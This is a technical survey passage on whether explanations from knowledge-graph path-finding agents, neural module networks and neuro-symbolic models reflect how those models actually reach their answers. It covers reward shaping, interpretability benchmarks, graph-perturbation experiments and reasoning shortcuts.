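At each step, MINERVA chooses one of the edges at its current entity, which it can follow in either direction. It can also stay where it is, which allows for shorter paths even though every walk has the same number of steps. A small network computes the probability of each option:

$$d_t=\mathrm{softmax}\left(A_t\,W_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W_1[h_t;o_t;r_q])\right)$$

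The vector $h_t$ summarises the path so far, $o_t$ represents the current entity and $r_q$ represents the relation in the query. The matrices $W_1$ and $W_2$ are learned. Each row of $A_t$ describes one option by concatenating the vectors of the edge's relation and the entity the edge leads to.

MINERVA trains without examples of correct paths. It gets a reward of 1 if it finishes on the right entity and 0 if it doesn't, and training makes the choices on rewarded paths more probable. At test time, it keeps the 50 most probable paths and ranks the entities they reach.

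Like other end-task supervision, this reward can't distinguish good paths from bad ones. Suppose an agent has to find where Ana's mother works, and always takes "works at" as its second step. At first it chooses "friend" with probability 0.6, "brother" with 0.3 and "mother" with 0.1. Only the last two lead to the hospital, so its average reward is 0.4. The training method, REINFORCE, changes the score behind each option, on average, in proportion to the option's probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward:

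- friend: 0.6 × (0 − 0.4) = −0.24
- brother: 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18
- mother: 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

"Brother" gains three times as much as "mother" only because the agent happened to try it more often. Once the agent reaches the hospital every time, the average reward is 1, so all the changes are 0 and the preference for "brother" stays.

*Multi-Hop Knowledge Graph Reasoning with Reward Shaping* (Lin, Socher and Xiong, 2018) describes the same problem with a path from Barack Obama to his birthplace, Hawaii. The path goes from Obama to John McCain through an endorsement, then to the United States, where McCain lives, and then to Hawaii, which is part of the United States. Bad paths usually outnumber good ones, so an agent tends to find a bad one first and keep returning to it.

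Their agent, MultiHop, randomly blocks some edges during training to force itself to try alternatives. It also changes the reward. The graph may lack some true facts, so when MultiHop finishes on an entity that the graph doesn't confirm, it receives an estimate $f$ of how likely the fact is, which comes from a separate model:

$$R=R_b+(1-R_b)\,f(e_s,r_q,e_T)$$

Here $R_b$ is the original reward of 0 or 1, and $e_s$ and $e_T$ are the first and last entities on the path.

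Blocking edges improved the ranking of correct answers on all five graphs Lin and colleagues tested. But neither change makes a bad path less rewarding than a good one, because $f$ depends on where the path starts and ends, not on its route. Lin and colleagues evaluated the answers and counted the paths the agent explored, but didn't check whether the paths made sense.

### Rating 16 million paths

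Lv, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Is Multi-Hop Reasoning Really Explainable?*, labelled MultiHop's paths by hand and judged more than 60% of them unreasonable. In one of their examples, the model has to find the manner of death of the actor Chuck Connors. It correctly answers "natural causes", but its path uses facts about where people were born and died, and goes through Los Angeles, which has no bearing on how Connors died. The path reaches the right answer because natural causes are the most common manner of death, so a path through almost anyone connected with Los Angeles is likely to end at that answer.

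To compare many models, Lv and colleagues built a benchmark called BIMR on a graph of 15,817 entities and 182 relations from Wikidata. For each fact in the test set, they collected every path of up to three steps between its two entities, which gave about 16 million paths. Replacing the entities with variables left 96,019 rules. For example, the path from Sheryl Crow to "guitarist" to "guitar" becomes the rule that people play the instrument their occupation uses. Each path gets the score of its rule.

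This was still too many rules to rate by hand, so Lv and colleagues used AnyBURL, a program that searches a graph for rules and estimates how reliable each one is. It gave 15,458 of the rules a confidence of at least 0.01, and these cover 14.8 million of the paths. Annotators rated up to ten example paths for each of these rules as reasonable (1), partially reasonable (0.5) or unreasonable (0), and the average became the rule's score. The other 80,561 rules got a fixed score of 0.005 or 0.069, based on the average ratings of two samples of 500.

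Annotators gave 0 to the rule that a film's cast includes its producer's spouse, although it correctly places Julie Andrews in *Victor/Victoria*. They evidently judged whether a path supports its conclusion, not just whether the conclusion is true. They weren't entirely consistent, since they gave the guitar path 1 for Sheryl Crow but 0.5 for Carly Simon.

The benchmark combines the ratings into three measures. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be the set of test facts, let $c_i$ be 1 if the model finds any path to the correct answer for fact $i$ and 0 otherwise, and let $S(p_i)$ be the rating of the model's highest-scoring path to that answer. Path recall (PR), local interpretability (LI) and global interpretability (GI) are then

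$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\sum_i c_i}{|\mathcal{T}|},\qquad \mathrm{LI}=\frac{\sum_i c_i\,S(p_i)}{\sum_i c_i},\qquad \mathrm{GI}=\mathrm{PR}\cdot\mathrm{LI}$$

The table shows five models' results, multiplied by 100. "Top answer" is the share of facts for which the model ranks the correct answer first.

| | Top answer | PR | LI | GI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINERVA | 37.5 | 70.7 | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| MultiHop (best version) | 41.8 | 89.4 | 30.6 | 27.4 |
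| RuleGuider (best version) | 38.8 | 89.3 | 34.3 | 30.6 |
| Neural-LP | 19.0 | 10.2 | 80.4 | 8.2 |
| AnyBURL | 45.9 | 98.9 | 38.4 | 38.0 |
| Upper bound | – | 99.9 | 63.4 | 63.4 |

RuleGuider, an extension of MultiHop that also rewards the agent for following AnyBURL's rules, has the highest global score of the path-finding agents, at 30.6. Choosing the best-rated path for every fact would score 63.4, which is the upper bound. This is below 100 because the graph has no fully reasonable short path for many facts, such as causes of death. RuleGuider scores less than half of the upper bound, so it often chooses a poor path when a better one is available.

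AnyBURL scores 38.0, but the benchmark may favour it because AnyBURL selected the rules that people rated. To check this, Lv and colleagues had annotators rate at least 300 paths from each model directly. AnyBURL scored 35.9 and RuleGuider 30.1, a smaller lead than on the benchmark.

Neural-LP's paths are by far the most reasonable, with a local score of 80.4, but it finds paths for only 10.2% of the facts. Its explanations use only high-confidence rules, which cover few of its predictions, as Tena Cucala and colleagues also found. A missing path lowers global interpretability as much as an unreasonable one does. That makes sense for measuring how much a model can explain, but an unreasonable path is more likely to mislead a reader than a missing one.

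The benchmark also rates paths that a user might never see. RuleGuider found a path to the correct answer for 89.3% of facts but ranked that answer first for only 38.8%, so more than half of its rated paths lead to answers that it ranked below another entity. A user would normally see the path to the top-ranked answer, but the benchmark doesn't rate that path when the answer is wrong.

### A real path can be a poor reason

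The ratings measure whether a path is convincing and whether it supports its conclusion, so they are evidence about plausibility and validity. They provide little evidence about faithfulness, because two models that output the same path get the same score regardless of how each chose it. *Theseus in the Graph*, which adapts MINERVA and MultiHop to questions in ordinary language, instead measures step accuracy by comparing each path with an annotated reference path.

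An agent's path is faithful by design in one sense, because the agent followed those edges and its answer is the entity where it stopped. The path through Los Angeles is an accurate record of a bad route, like the display that shows Carl.

But the path may still not show why the agent chose the answer. Each row of $A_t$ contains the vector of the entity that an edge leads to, so the agent can see each destination before it moves. It could learn that queries about manner of death usually end at "natural causes" and take any edge that leads there. It would then give that answer because it is common, and Los Angeles would matter only as a way to reach it. To test this, we could delete the edges to Los Angeles and see whether the agent finds another route to the same answer.

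An agent with no information about the entities its edges lead to would avoid the problem. According to Lin and colleagues, MINERVA's published results on two small graphs came from a version with all entity vectors set to zero, which has to choose edges by their relations. MultiHop always uses entity vectors. Neither paper compares the paths an agent finds with and without entity vectors.

### Altering the graph

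*Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation* (Raman, Chan et al., 2020) reports an intervention on a different type of question-answering model. These models process the question with a language model and combine the result with a vector that summarises nearby paths in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. The attention on each path is supposed to indicate which knowledge was important.

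Raman and colleagues trained each model on the original graph, then froze the model and retested it after altering every edge. Some alterations swapped relations at random or replaced each one with the least plausible alternative. Others connected edges to the wrong entities or deleted all but ten edges. The researchers also trained a program to choose unlikely relations while keeping the model's answers correct. The table gives the percentage of questions that one model, MHGRN, answered correctly in two multiple-choice sets.

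| | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|
| Model without a graph | 53.4 | 62.0 |
| Original graph | 57.2 | 68.0 |
| Relations swapped at random | 53.4 | 67.3 |
| Least plausible relations | 52.2 | 67.6 |
| Edges connected to wrong entities | 52.2 | 67.0 |
| All but ten edges deleted | 51.0 | 67.6 |
| Relations chosen by trained program | 55.5 | 67.7 |
| Graph vector set to zero | 54.0 | 66.4 |

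On OpenBookQA, deleting nearly the entire graph hardly changes the accuracy. Setting the graph vector to zero preserves 4.4 of the six points that the graph seemed to add. So most of the benefit can't come from facts that the model looks up when it answers, and a highlighted path is a poor explanation for most of these answers. Training with the graph may instead have improved the part of the model that reads the text.

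On CommonsenseQA, by contrast, the simple alterations remove the whole benefit, so the model does use the graph there. The trained program still preserved more than half of the gain with relations that make little sense, so the model doesn't need sensible relations. But this result is weaker evidence about how the model uses the original relations, because the program may have found unusual combinations that happen to work.

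Recommendation systems gave a clearer result about relations. On a set of film ratings, RippleNet scored 97.46 out of 100 with the original graph, 97.45 with the least plausible relations, and 90.22 after the deletions. The system evidently depends on which items are linked, but not on what the links mean. An explanation that named the relation would therefore cite something that had almost no effect on the recommendation.

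Raman and colleagues also asked three people to rate the paths with the most attention for 30 correctly answered questions from each question set. On a scale from 0 to 1, paths from the original graph scored about 0.36 for making sense, but only 0.08 and 0.11 for relevance to the question and answer. The raters agreed with one another only slightly, so the exact figures are uncertain, but these paths clearly didn't convince the raters.

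These findings don't transfer directly to MINERVA. The question-answering models can also get the answer from the text, but MINERVA can only answer with an entity it reaches, so deleting its edges would have to affect it. Scrambling its relation labels would be more informative, because an agent that still found the right entities would be choosing its steps by the entities they lead to, not by the relations it displays.

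### Language models that plan paths

More recent systems use a language model to choose the path. Luo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning on Graphs*, fine-tuned a model to write a plan of relations, such as "mother, works at". Their system, RoG, finds all the paths in the graph that match its plans, and the language model reads these paths and writes an answer.

In RoG's training, a plan counts as "faithful" if the graph contains a matching path from the entity in the question to an answer. By this definition, "brother, works at" is a faithful plan for finding where Ana's mother works. It could also be a training example, because RoG is trained on the shortest paths from the question's entity to the answer, and the paths through Bea and Carl are equally short.

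The shortest path to the right answer is often the wrong path. *The Path Matters* includes a search that is given the answer and takes the shortest path to it. On questions whose reference paths average 2.5 edges, its paths differed from the reference by an average of 1.67 edges, counting each edge added, removed or replaced to make them match.

The evaluation of RoG's plans has a similar weakness. It measures their faithfulness by how many correct answers the retrieved paths reach, a number that cannot fall when the system adds more plans, even irrelevant ones. Removing the paths is a better test, and it lowered F1 from 70.8 to 49.7 on WebQSP and from 56.2 to 33.8 on CWQ. The paths clearly influence the answers, but the model keeps about 70% of its WebQSP score without them, so many answers may not need the displayed path.

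Even when RoG uses a path, the path may not explain its choice. In one example, RoG must name the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The graph connects the winners, the St. Louis Cardinals, to both Busch Stadium and Roger Dean Stadium through the same relation. RoG correctly answers "Busch Stadium" and gives the path to it as the reason. But an equally good path leads to Roger Dean Stadium, so RoG must have chosen between them on some other basis, probably knowledge the model already had.

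*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) introduces a successor, GCR, that prevents the language model from inventing paths. The model can only write text that continues a path in the graph. A second language model then reads ten of these paths and writes the final answer.

The GCR study counts reasoning as faithful if the path exists in the graph, and reports that this is true for 100% of the correct answers. This result is guaranteed because the system is constrained to write only paths that are in the graph. When the researchers removed the constraint, the share of questions answered correctly on CWQ hardly changed, but only 48.1% of the correct answers came with a path in the graph, so the system can reach many correct answers without one.

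In one case, the unconstrained system gave Tampa in its path as the birthplace of the American football player JaMarcus Russell, then correctly answered that he was from Mobile, Alabama. The answer must therefore have come from somewhere other than the path. With the constraint, the path correctly ends at Mobile, but the model may still be relying on the same knowledge as before, and there is no longer a contradiction to reveal it.

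A path can also exist without supporting the answer. For a question about the historian Niall Ferguson's wife, GCR's path goes to his son Thomas and then to Thomas's parent, Ayaan Hirsi Ali. The answer is correct, but the same relations would lead back to Ferguson himself and to the mother of any of his children, whether or not he had married her.

### Where the answer came from

Some newer studies try to identify the source of an answer. *KG-TRACES* (2025) trains a language model to label each of its claims as coming from the graph or from its own inference. A judge found that the paths given to the model supported 81.0% of the claims labelled as coming from the graph. The labels are useful but wrong fairly often, and even a supported claim may not have influenced the answer.

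Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026), in *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, classify whole answers instead. An answer gets 1 if it comes directly from a search of the graph, 0.5 if the language model combines search results with its own knowledge, and 0 if it comes only from the model's memory. The average is the knowledge-grounded rate. On CWQ, with GPT-4.1-mini as the language model, two established systems that explore the graph step by step, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, had rates of 30.3 and 37.1 out of 100. The same model, prompted without the graph, still reached an F1 of about 47 on WebQSP, with a grounded rate of zero.

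Liu and colleagues attribute much of the problem to conditions that the systems never check against the graph. Their example is the question of which American directors have worked with Best Actor Oscar winners. A system may find a correct path to the British director Tom Hooper and then wrongly classify him as American from memory. The displayed path would not include that mistaken step.

Their own system turns such conditions into relations it can check. The language model chooses the relations, but a database query normally returns the answer. This raised the grounded rate on CWQ to 69.1. When an answer comes directly from a query, the displayed relations determine it. The grounded rate doesn't measure whether the relations are correct.

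*The Path Matters* compares two approaches using the same small language models. In simple navigation, which resembles MINERVA, the model chooses one edge at a time, and the entity where it stops is the answer. The more elaborate approach, modelled on Think-on-Graph, searches for a path and then has the language model write an answer. The table shows the percentage correct on questions with a single answer, with the search keeping only one path at a time.

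| | Simple navigation | Search: end of path | Search: written answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | 72.8 | 28.9 | 41.2 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 89.4 | 30.3 | 48.3 |
| Qwen3 8B | 82.4 | 54.7 | 70.0 |

With search, each model's written answers were correct 12 to 18 percentage points more often than its paths. On at least that share of questions, the model answered correctly even though its path ended at the wrong entity. Some paths may have reached the right entity and then gone past it, but the models probably answered other questions from memory.

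*The Path Matters* found that simple navigation was more accurate than search for all three models and produced paths closer to the reference paths. Ministral's paths differed from the reference by an average of 0.36 edges with simple navigation and 1.50 with search. The two approaches used different prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of writing the answer separately. But in this experiment, requiring the answer to be the end of the path didn't make the models less accurate.

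## Neural module networks: modules that do not do what they are named for

The graph fixes the meaning of each entity on a displayed path, because it records which node is Ana's mother and which edges leave it. Neural module networks answer questions about photographs and passages of text, where the meaning of a step isn't fixed in advance. They turn a question into a program of operations with names such as "find" and "count". Each operation is a small network, or module, that learns what to do in training, whatever name a programmer gave it.

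### From a sentence to a program

Subramanian and colleagues built one such network for NLVR2, a dataset where each example has two photographs and a sentence that is either true or false of them. The program for "All the dogs are black" is

`equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))`

The network runs this from the inside out. An object detector first proposes boxes around regions of the photographs. The module `find[dogs]` gives every box a probability, which should be near 1 if the box contains a dog and near 0 otherwise. Next, `filter[black]` should lower the probabilities for dogs that aren't black. `count` turns each set of probabilities into a number, and `equal` compares the two numbers.

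A second network answers questions from DROP, a dataset of passages whose questions often require counting, sorting or arithmetic. Its `find` module spreads probability over the words of the passage instead of over boxes. For a question about the longest touchdown in a football report, `find[touchdown]` should select every touchdown, and `find-max-num` should pick the one with the largest number.

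End-task supervision doesn't require a module to do the job it is named for, even though the probabilities look like a record of how the network reached its answer. Suppose a photograph has four bounding boxes, and the question is how many dogs are black. The program is `count(filter[black](find[dogs]))`, and `count` adds up the probabilities.

| | Black dog | Black dog | White dog | Black cat | Total |
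|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended `find` | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | |
| Intended `filter` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Collapsed `find` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | |
| Collapsed `filter` | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

In the collapsed version, `find` selects only the black dogs and `filter` passes its input through unchanged. Both versions answer 2, so training on this question can't favour the intended one. They would differ on the sentence "All the dogs are black", where the first count should be 3, but the collapsed network gets 2 for both counts and answers "true". Whether a module learns its intended job therefore depends partly on which other questions use it.

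### Checking every module

To find out what modules learn, Subramanian and colleagues collected the correct output of every module for 536 examples from NLVR2 and 215 from DROP. They ran the correct program for each example, so that mistakes in writing the program wouldn't count against the modules.

For images, a module selects a box if it gives the box a probability above 0.5. The box is correct if the area it shares with a box an annotator drew is more than half of the area the two cover together. The overall measure is F1, but even perfect modules could score only 0.89 because the detector misses some objects.

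For text, the measure is an error, so lower is better. If the correct output consists of $N$ stretches of text $s_1,\dots,s_N$, and the module gives word $j$ the probability $p_j$, the error is

$$I=-\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\sum_{j\in s_i}p_j$$

The size of this error is hard to interpret because even a correct module can have a large one. A module's probabilities add up to 1 over the whole passage, so a module that divides them equally among four correct stretches of text gets an error of 4 × ln 4, or about 5.5. The measure is more useful for comparing networks on the same questions.

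Subramanian and colleagues call this agreement with human expectations "module-wise faithfulness", although it is step accuracy. They chose the word because someone who reads only the program will expect `find[dogs]` to find all the dogs, so if it doesn't, the program misdescribes the network. This is a fair criticism of the program as an explanation. But the displayed probabilities are a separate explanation. In the collapsed example, they correctly show that `find` left out the white dog, and `count` does use them.

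The table gives the results on images. The networks differ in how they count, in whether other words in the sentence can influence a module, and in whether `find` and `filter` received extra training.

| Network | Answer accuracy (%) | F1, all modules | F1, `find` only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flexible count | 71.2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Count by adding probabilities | 68.4 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Count with overlap correction | 69.6 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
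| … and context removed | 67.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| … and extra training | 69.6 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| … and both | 68.7 | 0.47 | 0.52 |

The network with the best answers has by far the worst steps. A similar model with no modules at all gets 71.7%, so the flexible network's program adds an apparent explanation without improving the answers. (Its average precision and recall are both 0.39, well above its F1 of 0.11. This is possible because the scores are averages over examples, and precision and recall must often have been high on different ones.)

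The best design's answer accuracy is 2.5 points lower, but its F1 is about four times as high. That F1, 0.47, is still only about half the maximum possible with this detector, and the average precision is 0.42, so readers can't trust even this network's boxes. Its steps score much higher for common objects. `find[dogs]` averages 0.71, compared with 0.22 for a roll of toilet paper and 0.05 for a safety pin.

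### How a module loses its job

The flexible `count` module is the clearest cause. It multiplies each box's probability by a vector that describes the box's contents, adds up the results, and passes the total through two more layers. Because `count` also receives the visual information, it can learn to recognise the dogs itself, and training then puts little pressure on `find` to do so. In one example, `find` gives most boxes meaningless probabilities, but `count` still produces the correct number, three. The displayed probabilities are wrong in this case and probably also unfaithful. Intervening on them could test whether they are unfaithful.

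Adding up the probabilities removes this bypass, because the total depends on nothing else, but it creates new counting errors. Twenty boxes with a probability of 5% each add up to one dog, and two overlapping boxes around the same dog count twice. The third design, which has fewer than 300 trainable parameters, learns to merge overlapping boxes and ignore unlikely ones, still without any visual information. Both designs raise F1 only from 0.11 to 0.28, so most of the displayed probabilities can still be wrong even when the network is forced to use them.

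A second cause is that modern language encoders mix information from the whole sentence into every word's vector, so in the phrase "red car", the vector for "car" may also carry "red". A module that receives only the word "car" can then search for red cars, as in the collapsed example, and leave `filter` with nothing to do. Subramanian and colleagues show a case where `find[llamas]` selects no llamas, presumably because the sentence also mentions eating and none of the llamas in the photographs are eating. When they blanked out every word except the ones meant for the module, it found the llamas. Across the dataset, this raised F1 from 0.28 to 0.33 but lowered answer accuracy by 2.3 points.

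The extra training supplies the missing feedback. Before training the model on NLVR2, the researchers trained `find` and `filter` on questions such as "Are there any red cars?" from GQA, another image dataset, whose labels show which boxes are correct. This resembles training on gold paths, except that the labels come from a different dataset. The extra training raised F1 to 0.36 with no loss of accuracy, and it helped more when the researchers also removed the context.

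On text, too, a missing module can leave another module to do its work. Without `find-max-num`, the program for the longest touchdown shrinks to `find[touchdown]`, and `find` has to pick out the longest one by itself. The opposite mistake is to include a module that can do everything. One version of the text network has an `extract-answer` module that predicts the answer directly from the passage, which gives the network a shortcut around the intermediate steps.

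| Text network | Answer F1 | Error in module outputs |
|---|---|---|
| No example programs, with `extract-answer` | 63.5 | 9.5 |
| No example programs, without `extract-answer` | 60.8 | 6.9 |
| Example programs for 4,000 questions | 65.3 | 11.2 |
| … and labels for some module outputs | 65.7 | 6.5 |
| … without sorting and comparison modules | 63.8 | 8.4 |

The error of 11.2 is the worst in the table, although that network was trained on example programs. Learning the right sequence of operations evidently didn't teach it to perform each one correctly. Adding labels for module outputs reduced the error to 6.5 and slightly improved the answers. Simple heuristics produced these labels, and only for the two modules that look up numbers and dates, but the error of the ordinary `find` module also fell, from 13.7 to 7.6. This is presumably because the module that looks up a touchdown's length needs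 the right touchdowns as input to output the right number.

Subramanian and colleagues write that removing the sorting and comparison modules significantly worsened the error, to 8.4. That is worse than 6.5 but better than 11.2. The network without those modules presumably had the extra labels too, although the paper's table doesn't make this clear.

### Accurate modules on unfamiliar questions

If modules perform the operations they are named for, they should be easier to recombine in new ways. Subramanian and colleagues tested this on images by training on short programs and testing on longer ones, by adding a second `filter`, and by combining two types of module that had never appeared together in training. More accurate modules didn't help, and the network with the least accurate steps tended to perform best.

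The text experiment had the opposite result. The network was trained on questions that ask for a maximum or which of two things is greater, and was tested on questions that ask for a minimum or which is less. Its answer F1 was 32.3 without labels for module outputs and 78.3 with them.

The structure of the two tasks may explain the difference. A `find` module that has learned to select only the longest touchdown is useless when the question is about the shortest, so the text network needs `find` to do what it is named for. On images, the flexible `count` module can work from the visual information even if the earlier modules are wrong. The other networks depend on those modules, and a longer program gives them more chances to go wrong. The text result also doesn't isolate the effect of accurate steps, because the labels gave that network information the other one lacked.

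### Four sums with three solutions

Research on reasoning shortcuts explains why correct answers are not enough to determine what a step means. It mostly concerns neuro-symbolic networks, in which a neural network recognises concepts in the input and a fixed logical rule derives the answer from them. In a standard test, the network receives two images of handwritten digits and is trained on their sum. It has to recognise the digits without being given labels for them.

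Marconato, Bortolotti and colleagues (2024), in *BEARS Make Neuro-Symbolic Models Aware of their Reasoning Shortcuts*, use a small version of this test with the digits from 0 to 4. The training data contains only four sums:

- 0 + 0 = 0
- 0 + 1 = 1
- 2 + 3 = 5
- 2 + 4 = 6

Suppose the network reads each image separately, so that it always gives the same reading to the same digit. The first sum forces it to read 0 as 0, and the second then forces it to read 1 as 1. For the other three digits, the readings of 2 and 3 must add up to 5, and the readings of 2 and 4 must add up to 6. Three solutions use only the digits from 0 to 4:

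| | 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | "2 + 3" | "2 + 4" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 + 2 = 5 | 3 + 3 = 6 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 4 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 2 = 6 |

All three solutions get every training sum right, so distinguishing them requires new sums, not more images of the same four. Given 3 + 4, a network with the first shortcut computes 2 + 3 and outputs 5. The training data leaves out eleven pairs of digits, and both shortcuts get all of them wrong except 1 + 1.

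In the experiments, three kinds of neuro-symbolic network got at least 90% of the familiar sums right but recognised only about 43% of the digits. A network with either shortcut would recognise 50% of the digits if the four sums were equally common, so the result is close to what the equations predict. These neuro-symbolic networks got almost all unseen sums wrong and were very confident about the digits they misread.

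An intervention wouldn't reveal this kind of error. Suppose a network with the first shortcut is given a 2 and a 3, displays "3" and "2", and answers 5. If we replace the displayed "3" with "0", the answer changes to 2, which is the sum of the displayed digits. The answer depends entirely on the displayed steps, even though both are wrong.

This failure is stranger than going through Carl instead of Bea. Carl is a particular person in the graph, so a reader who sees his name displayed knows where the model went. In the network with the first shortcut, the symbol "3" means that the image shows a 2 or a 4, so a reader who takes it to mean three misunderstands the computation even though the display reports it correctly.

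### Counting the alternatives

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, derive a formula for the number of solutions. Let $g$ be the true concepts in an example, $\beta$ the rule that turns concepts into an answer, and $\alpha$ a possible way of reading the concepts. The number of readings that fit the training data is

$$\sum_{\alpha}\mathbb{1}\left\{\beta(\alpha(g))=\beta(g)\ \text{for every } g \text{ in the training data}\right\}$$

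The expression in braces contributes 1 if the reading gives the right answer on every example, and 0 otherwise. One solution is always the intended reading, and any others are reasoning shortcuts. With five digits there are 5⁵ = 3,125 ways to assign readings, and the four sums rule out all but three. The formula assumes that each input determines its concepts and that the concepts determine the answer, as they do in addition.

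Complete data doesn't always remove the shortcuts. A network that looks at both images together can output any two digits with the right sum, such as 1 and 4 for images of 2 and 3, even if it was trained on every possible pair. Marconato and colleagues trained 30 networks of each of three kinds on complete addition data, to near-perfect accuracy on the sums. Depending on the kind, 83% to 100% of them had learned a shortcut.

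When the researchers made the networks process each image separately, none of them did. This is because the complete data includes sums such as 1 + 1 = 2 and 2 + 2 = 4, and a network that reads both copies of a digit the same way can get all of these sums right only by reading the digits correctly. Separate processing has the same purpose as blanking out the other words in the sentence for `find[llamas]`, although blanking out words helped far less.

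Even this can fail with a different rule. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of the field, gives the example of two binary digits and a rule that checks whether they differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gives the right answer for every pair, so no amount of data will correct it.

A well-known example is a car that must stop if it sees a red light or a pedestrian. A network can treat pedestrians as red lights and still stop whenever it should. It would then explain that it stopped for a red light when there was only a pedestrian. If engineers reused the network in an ambulance, with a new rule that allows it to pass red lights in an emergency, the ambulance could drive at pedestrians.

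The 2023 study also ran tests on a real driving dataset with 21 concepts, such as whether the road is clear. DeepProbLog, which combines a neural network with exact logical rules, had an F1 of 71.4% for actions but only 39.4% for concepts. Training on concept labels raised the concept F1 to 60.5% and lowered the action F1 to 68.2%. These scores are weaker evidence for the theory than the digit experiments because the network often got the actions wrong too, so some of its concept errors may be ordinary mistakes rather than shortcuts.

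### Ruling out the wrong readings

The four sums also show how the main remedies work. Adding the sum 2 + 2 = 4 would force the network to read 2 correctly, and the readings of 3 and 4 would follow. Requiring the network to predict products as well as sums would rule out both shortcuts. The first reads 2 × 4 as 3 × 3, which gives 9 instead of 8, and the second reads 2 × 3 as 4 × 1, which gives 4 instead of 6. Marconato and colleagues tried adding products in 2023, with different digit pairs. DeepProbLog's F1 for recognising digits was 0% after training on sums alone, 37.6% on products alone, and 99.8% on both.

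Another remedy is to make the network reconstruct each image from its reading. Both shortcuts merge digits, the first by giving 2 and 4 the same reading and the second by doing the same with 1 and 3, and a network that had to reconstruct the images would be penalized for this. This should work for the four sums, but it doesn't work in general. In a harder test with all ten digits, where the training data has 49 shortcuts, DeepProbLog's digit F1 stayed at 0.1% with either reconstruction alone or labels for some of the digits alone. Only combinations helped. Labels together with a term that encourages the network to use all ten digits equally often raised the score to 88.0%, and adding reconstruction raised it to 96.2%.

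One of the three kinds of network in that test computes its answers with an extra trained layer instead of exact addition. Its F1 on sums stayed above 99%, but no combination raised its F1 on digits above 61.5%. Marconato and colleagues suspect that the extra layer's flexibility caused this. Flexibility was also the problem with the `count` module. The theory assumes a fixed rule, but a neural module network also has to learn `count` and its other later modules, so it has even more ways to reach the right answer with the wrong steps.

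A network can learn concepts from very few labels if it uses them well. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) trains networks to recognise a concept by its similarity to labelled examples, called prototypes. With one labelled example of each digit, DeepProbLog's digit F1 on the same ten-digit test rose from 4% to 96%. On a task about coloured shapes, F1 rose from 25% to 94%. According to the 2025 overview, the method assumes that images of the same concept form clusters in the network's internal representation, which is plausible for digits but less so for concepts without a clear visual form.

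Knowing before training whether shortcuts exist would be useful. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) treats the training data as a set of constraints and traces shortcuts to symmetries among them. The overview describes its procedure for checking whether only the intended reading satisfies the constraints. A simpler check is whether swapping two concepts turns one valid reading into another. If it does, shortcuts exist, but this check can miss shortcuts. For example, no swap of two digits preserves all of the four sums, yet they have two shortcuts.

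Even if the shortcuts can't be removed, BEARS can help users spot the steps they affect. It trains several networks to get the sums right while reading the digits differently from one another, then averages their readings. If one network reads 2 as 3 and another reads it as 4, the average is uncertain, which warns users not to trust that step. On the four sums, this reduced the average gap between DeepProbLog's confidence in its digits and its accuracy from 0.69 to 0.37. However, the averaged reading of 1 was also uncertain, although the sum 0 + 1 = 1 should have settled it. BEARS can't identify the correct reading, but it helps researchers decide what to label. On a task with coloured shapes, 50 labels chosen with BEARS brought concept accuracy above 90%, while 50 chosen at random left it at around 75%.

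### Predicting failures from the modules

Most users have no gold outputs to check the modules' outputs against, and can only judge from the display whether the network is about to fail. People made the same judgment in the 2018 study by Hu and colleagues, which compared a network trained on expert-written module sequences with one trained without them.

At each step, their network runs all the modules and averages the results, using weights that it computes from the question. A display of only the top module therefore leaves something out, although usually not much. When the network is trained without expert sequences, the top module typically has over 98% of the weight. When the researchers forced the network to use only the top module, its accuracy on questions about images of simple shapes fell by less than four points, to 90.0%. The answers to at least a few questions therefore depended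 on modules that the display omits.

The study also included MAC, a network that has no named modules but works in steps, highlighting words and parts of the image at each step. For each network, evaluators judged 100 successes and 100 failures.

| | Clarity (1 to 4) | Failures predicted (%) | Answer accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modules, expert sequences | 3.47 | 54.5 | 96.5 |
| Modules, no expert sequences | 3.33 | 62.5 | 93.0 |
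| MAC | 2.46 | 56.5 | 98.9 |

Named modules had a large effect on how well people thought they understood the network, but much less effect on what they could predict. The network that evaluators found clearest was no easier to predict than MAC, which they found least clear. The other module network's six-point lead over MAC could easily be due to chance with so few examples.

People who rated clarity may have found MAC harder to follow partly because it showed them more steps. MAC always took twelve, while the module networks took fewer on average. Hu and colleagues also showed the final answer to the people who rated clarity but not to those who predicted failures. Knowing the answer may have made the steps seem more sensible, particularly when the module names suggested what each step should do.

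## Question answering over text: answers without the intermediate facts

Module networks show a reader boxes in a photograph or weights over the words of a passage. Systems that answer questions from several documents usually show the sentences or passages meant to support the answer, which are easier to read. *HotpotQA* (Yang, Qi et al., 2018) is a dataset of 112,779 questions for training and testing such systems. For most questions, crowd workers saw the opening paragraphs of two Wikipedia articles, where one paragraph links to the other article, and were asked to write a question that needed both paragraphs. They also marked the sentences that determine the answer, which Yang and colleagues call supporting facts.

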